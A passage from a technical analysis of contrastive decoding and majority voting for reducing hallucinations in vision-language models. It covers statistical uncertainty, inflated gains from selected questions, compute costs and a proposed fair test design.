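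Each score would have a standard error of about seven points with 50 questions, or about five with 100. Comparing methods on the same questions reduces the error, but not by enough to rule out chance. With 50 questions, the combination would have got four more right than the baseline. Even if it corrected four answers and introduced no new errors, chance would produce such a one-sided result, in either direction, one time in eight. With 100 questions, the gain would be eight, which might consist of 12 corrections and four new errors. Chance would produce a difference at least that large about 8% of the time.

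The interaction is even less certain because it depends on all four scores. With 50 questions, it would disappear if MACD's single answers had been correct on three more questions.

The scores are also much lower than in the paper's main results, where the same model scored 62% with ordinary decoding and 71% with MACD. A random sample of 50 questions from the main test would almost never give a score as low as 42%. A high temperature can reduce the accuracy of single answers, but a large vote should recover much of that loss, and the vote reached only 44%. The questions or the prompts probably differed in a way the paper does not describe. If the questions were yes/no, the combination's 50% is no better than guessing.

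### How the pattern could arise

A contrast can leave single-sample accuracy unchanged and still improve a vote. Suppose that with ordinary decoding, a single answer is right 70% of the time on 44% of the questions and 20% of the time on the rest. With MACD, it is right 70% of the time on half of the questions and 14% of the time on the other half. The average is the same:

0.44 × 0.70 + 0.56 × 0.20 = 0.42

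0.50 × 0.70 + 0.50 × 0.14 = 0.42

On yes/no questions, a very large vote would score 44% with ordinary decoding and 50% with MACD, as in the test.

In this example, MACD makes the right answer the more probable one on 6% of the questions and makes an existing error more consistent on another 50%. The two effects cancel out in the accuracy of single answers. Voting accuracy improves, however, because the first effect corrects some majority answers, while the second costs almost nothing on questions where the majority answer was already wrong. Contrastive decoding can have both effects, as in the earlier examples of the missing fork and the shadow mistaken for a fork.

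The size of the vote matters in this example, as the binomial formula shows:

| Answers per vote | Ordinary decoding | MACD | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.0% | 42.0% | 0 |
| 5 | 40.1% | 42.9% | 2.9 |
| 11 | 41.2% | 46.2% | 5.0 |
| 21 | 42.9% | 48.7% | 5.8 |
| 41 | 43.8% | 49.8% | 6.0 |
| Very many | 44.0% | 50.0% | 6.0 |

With five answers, voting would make ordinary decoding worse. A vote that small would need different probabilities to match the published scores.

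A vote of five could produce a similar pattern even if MACD never changed the more probable answer. Suppose ordinary decoding is right 73% of the time on half of the questions and 11% of the time on the other half, and MACD changes these figures to 83% and 1%. Single answers again average 42% in both cases, while a vote of five scores 44% with ordinary decoding and 48% with MACD. Here MACD only makes the model more consistent, so its usual answer is more likely to win a vote of five. A larger vote with ordinary decoding would reach 50% without any contrast.

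If the model answered directly in this second example, greedy decoding would also score 50%, with or without MACD. In the first example, greedy decoding would score 44% alone and 50% with MACD, so MACD would help but voting would be unnecessary. The published scores are not enough to tell which case applies.

Drawing only one answer per question also makes the interaction hard to measure. In the first example, the randomness of the single answers alone would give the estimated interaction a standard error of at least eight points with 50 questions and six with 100. Averaging the accuracy of the answers already drawn for the votes could reduce this error without more sampling, because it estimates single-sample accuracy much more precisely.

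### Estimating the effect from greedy decoding

Greedy decoding and a large vote normally agree on direct yes/no answers, so we can estimate how much contrast would improve a large vote by comparing greedy decoding with and without it.

Zhang and colleagues ran this comparison on EventHallusion with their own method, Temporal Contrastive Decoding. It uses VCD's formula, but the altered input is the same video with fewer frames, which hides some of the motion while keeping the objects visible. For LLaVA-NeXT-Video, the original input had 32 frames and the altered one had eight.

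Tang and colleagues compared decoding methods on six image benchmarks, and their default for LLaVA-NeXT-8B was also greedy decoding. The table shows accuracy in percent. The last three rows are results with VCD.

| Benchmark | Model | Greedy | Greedy with contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| EventHallusion, yes/no | LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 64.8 | 67.5 |
| EventHallusion, yes/no | VideoChat2 | 32.8 | 34.7 |
| EventHallusion, yes/no | VILA | 63.3 | 66.5 |
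| ViLP | LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 51.5 | 54.3 |
| MME | LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 79.6 | 78.1 |
| All six image benchmarks | LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 70.5 | 70.7 |

On EventHallusion, contrastive decoding raised the number of correct answers by 8 to 13 out of 409 for each of the three models. Each gain alone could be due to chance, but all three models improved. The result depends on tuning, because Zhang and colleagues report that the method did much worse with an α of 1 than with 0.5.

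VCD answered 20 more of the 720 questions correctly on ViLP, which pits the image against the language prior, but 28 fewer of the 1,899 on MME, a broader test. This fits the idea that contrastive decoding helps most when the language prior causes the errors.

These comparisons suggest that contrast can correct some errors that would remain after a vote over many samples, although Yin and colleagues' POPE results showed almost no such gain. The comparisons do not show what happens with a chain of thought. In that setting, the contrast also affects every token of the reasoning, and the plausibility constraint may make the sampled responses more alike by removing unusual words.

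### Self-Critical Inference

A limited literature search found no other test that combined contrastive decoding with voting over repeated samples from one VLM. Some experiments are similar, such as Qu and colleagues' combination of MVP with VCD, which had mixed results on POPE.

Self-Critical Inference, which Tang and colleagues published in 2026, combines several prompts with several altered images. Let z(y | v, q) be the logit of token y given image v and prompt q. With N reworded prompts and M altered images, the method calculates

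TC(y) = maxᵢ z(y | v⁰, qⁱ), for i from 0 to N

VC(y) = z(y | v⁰, q⁰) − (1/M) Σⱼ z(y | vʲ, q⁰), for j from 1 to M

p(y) ∝ exp(TC(y)/τ₁ + VC(y)/τ₂)

where v⁰ and q⁰ are the original image and prompt. The first term, TC, takes each token's highest logit under any of the prompts. The second, VC, is the contrast between the real image and the average of the altered ones. The numbers τ₁ and τ₂ control the weight of each term.

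The main version uses five inputs: the original, two reworded prompts and two altered images. One prompt adds an instruction to think about the details in the image, and the other gives a similar instruction in a different language. One altered image is completely black and the other is mostly noise. Without the reworded prompts, and with the usual settings of τ₁ = 2 and τ₂ = 0.2, the method is equivalent to VCD with an α of 10 and a temperature of 2, which is a much stronger contrast than VCD's usual α of 1.

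### Why merging logits is not voting

Voting gives each prompt's answer equal weight, but taking the highest logit for each answer across prompts can make the result depend on a single prompt. Suppose two prompts each give "Yes" a logit of 2 and "No" a logit of 1, while a third gives "Yes" 0 and "No" 4. A vote over each prompt's most probable answer returns "Yes" by two to one. The highest logits are 2 for "Yes" and 4 for "No", so the second method returns "No".

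The maximum also depends on the overall level of each prompt's logits, which has no effect on that prompt's probabilities. Adding 10 to every logit under one prompt, for example, would make its logits the highest for nearly every token, and the other prompts would hardly matter.

Self-Critical Inference also produces only one text. All the prompts continue from the same earlier tokens, so the method does not explore separate lines of reasoning as voting does. It could generate several texts and take a vote, but Tang and colleagues did not test this.

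### Results on selected questions

Tang and colleagues mainly report results on questions they selected separately for each model. From a pool of 13,251 questions, they kept those that met either of two conditions when the model used greedy decoding:

- The model gave the same wrong answer with the original image, the black image and the noised image.
- Its answer to the original prompt differed from its answers to the reworded prompts.

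For Qwen2-VL-7B, this left 1,756 questions, about 13% of the pool. Of these, 1,407 met the first condition, 563 met the second, and 214 met both. The table shows accuracy on the selected questions.

| Inputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original only | 14.52% |
| Original and two reworded prompts | 14.98% |
| Original and two altered images | 28.46% |
| All five | 29.50% |

Nearly all of the gain comes from the image contrast. The prompts add 0.46 points alone and 1.04 with the contrast, so combining the two adds about 0.6 points, or ten questions, beyond their separate effects. In a smaller version with one reworded prompt and one altered image, the prompt lowered accuracy by 0.2 points alone but raised it by 3.0 points with the contrast. Whether the parts reinforce each other therefore depends on the set-up.

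The way the questions were chosen inflates these gains. Greedy decoding is always wrong on the questions that met the first condition, so changing its answer cannot lower the score. Qwen2-VL scored 6.1% on these questions instead of zero because its default decoding is random. Its score rose to 10.9% when it answered from the noised image alone, although that image contained much less information.

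The method also uses the same altered images and prompts that were used to select the questions. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that this could favor the method, and they ran each model on the questions selected for the other. The gain for Qwen2-VL fell from 15.0 points to 2.5, and the gain for LLaVA-NeXT fell from 15.4 to 3.7.

On all 13,251 questions, Self-Critical Inference raised Qwen2-VL's accuracy from 80.58% to 80.98%, a net gain of 53 correct answers. VCD alone, which is simpler, reached 80.86%, only about 16 fewer correct answers than Self-Critical Inference. On a separate set of 3,315 validation questions, Self-Critical Inference scored 81.03%, slightly below ordinary decoding's 81.12%.

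The full test used a stricter plausibility constraint, with β at 0.8 instead of 0.3. If all the prompts give the same logits on a two-option question, the contrast can overturn an answer whose probability is as high as 92% when β is 0.3, but only as high as 61% when β is 0.8. The stricter constraint limits both the harm on questions the model already gets right and the corrections on those it gets wrong. Without any constraint, accuracy on the validation questions fell to 68.93%. The large gain on the selected questions and the small gain on the full set therefore come from different settings.

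### Gains that overlap

Methods that correct different answers can still have overlapping gains. *Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models* (Lee, Tsai and Chiu, 2024) compares four altered inputs for contrastive decoding: a noised image, no image, a low-resolution image, and an image edited to include the object in the question. It tests three VLMs on POPE and MME.

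Average accuracy was 78.5% without contrast and between 81.0% and 82.4% with one altered input. Using all four altered inputs together, with more weight on those that left the model less certain, gave 83.3%. This is a gain of 4.8 points, compared with 12.9 points if the four separate gains are added together.

Each input corrected a largely different set of answers, so Lee and colleagues had expected the inputs to complement each other. But each also turned some right answers into wrong ones. Another likely reason for the overlap is that every contrast removed some of the same sampling noise. LLaVA-1.5's baseline scores on POPE almost exactly match those that Leng and colleagues reported for random sampling. The four contrasts together raised its average over the three settings to 85.1%, about the same as the 85.5% that Yin and colleagues measured for greedy decoding alone.

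Voting also removes this noise, so its gains could overlap with those of contrast in the same way.

### Equal samples and equal compute

Two votes over the same number of answers can require very different amounts of compute. MACD runs the model twice per token, so a vote over nine answers with MACD takes as many passes as an ordinary vote over 18 answers of the same length, plus the compute needed to choose the masks.

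Optimizing the masks adds relatively little time to a vote, because all the answers to a question can share them. In one of the timing tests by Xiao and Zhou, a question took 768 milliseconds with ordinary decoding, 956 with one step of mask optimization and 1,171 with three, or about 108 milliseconds for each additional step. Going from one step to three raised accuracy only from 48.8% to 49.8%, so one step gave most of the benefit.

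How much computation voting takes depends on the answer format. If the model answers in one word, a single pass gives the probability of every answer, so drawing more samples takes almost no extra computation. MACD also has to process a second version of the video, so it takes much more computation than plain voting. With a chain of thought, most of the computation usually goes into generating the responses, and MACD's second pass at each token roughly doubles that part.

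Self-Critical Inference processes several inputs for every token. Tang and colleagues measured its speed with Qwen2-VL on one graphics processor, relative to ordinary decoding:

| Inputs | One after another | In one batch |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.96 times as long | 1.29 times as long |
| 5 | 5.01 times as long | 1.81 times as long |
| 7 | 6.68 times as long | 2.48 times as long |

Batching shortens the wait because the processor handles the inputs in parallel, but it does not reduce the number of calculations. Voting can use batches too, so a fair speed comparison would batch both methods.

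Some decoding methods are much slower than greedy decoding. In *Test-Time Hallucination Control in Large Vision-Language Models*, Tamjidi, Dastmalchi and colleagues (2026) found that LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote 0.72 captions per second with greedy decoding and 0.02 with HALC, a method that contrasts different regions of the image. HALC reduced the share of captions with an invented object from 20.4% to 16.9%, but the model could have written about 36 greedy captions in the time HALC took for one. Another method could use that time to sample several captions and check their objects.

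### A fair test

A test of the combination needs both methods switched on and off, greedy decoding, and a plain vote with the extra compute. For a chain of thought and votes over nine answers, the main conditions would be:

| Condition | Approximate cost, in ordinary answers | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1 | Baseline without sampling noise |
| Greedy decoding with contrast | 2 | Effect of contrast without voting |
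| Vote over 9 answers | 9 | Effect of voting without contrast |
| Vote over 9 answers with contrast | 18, plus the masks | Combined effect |
| Vote over 19 answers | 19 | Effect of spending the extra compute on voting |

Averaging the accuracy of the individual answers in each nine-answer vote would also give the single-sample scores. The combination would be worth the extra computation if it beat both the vote over 19 answers and greedy decoding with contrast. Beating only the vote over nine ordinary answers would not be enough, because more ordinary samples might give the same gain.

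All conditions should use the same prompt and answer format, since a change of format alone produced very large gains in Zheng and Kurban's audit. Researchers should choose α, β and the temperature on separate questions. They should tune the temperature for ordinary voting as carefully as for the combination, because contrast also changes how much the samples vary.

The results should include both accuracy and the rate of wrong "yes" answers about absent objects or events. They should also include a control, like the one in the July 2026 audit, that shifts every answer towards "yes" or "no" by a constant amount.

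The number of questions needed to compare the combination with the plain vote depends on how often their results differ. If they differ on a fifth of the questions, about 430 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting a six-point difference at the 5% significance level. EventHallusion has nearly that many, with 409 yes/no questions. Detecting a two-point difference would take about 3,900, which is fewer than the 9,000 POPE questions about COCO images.
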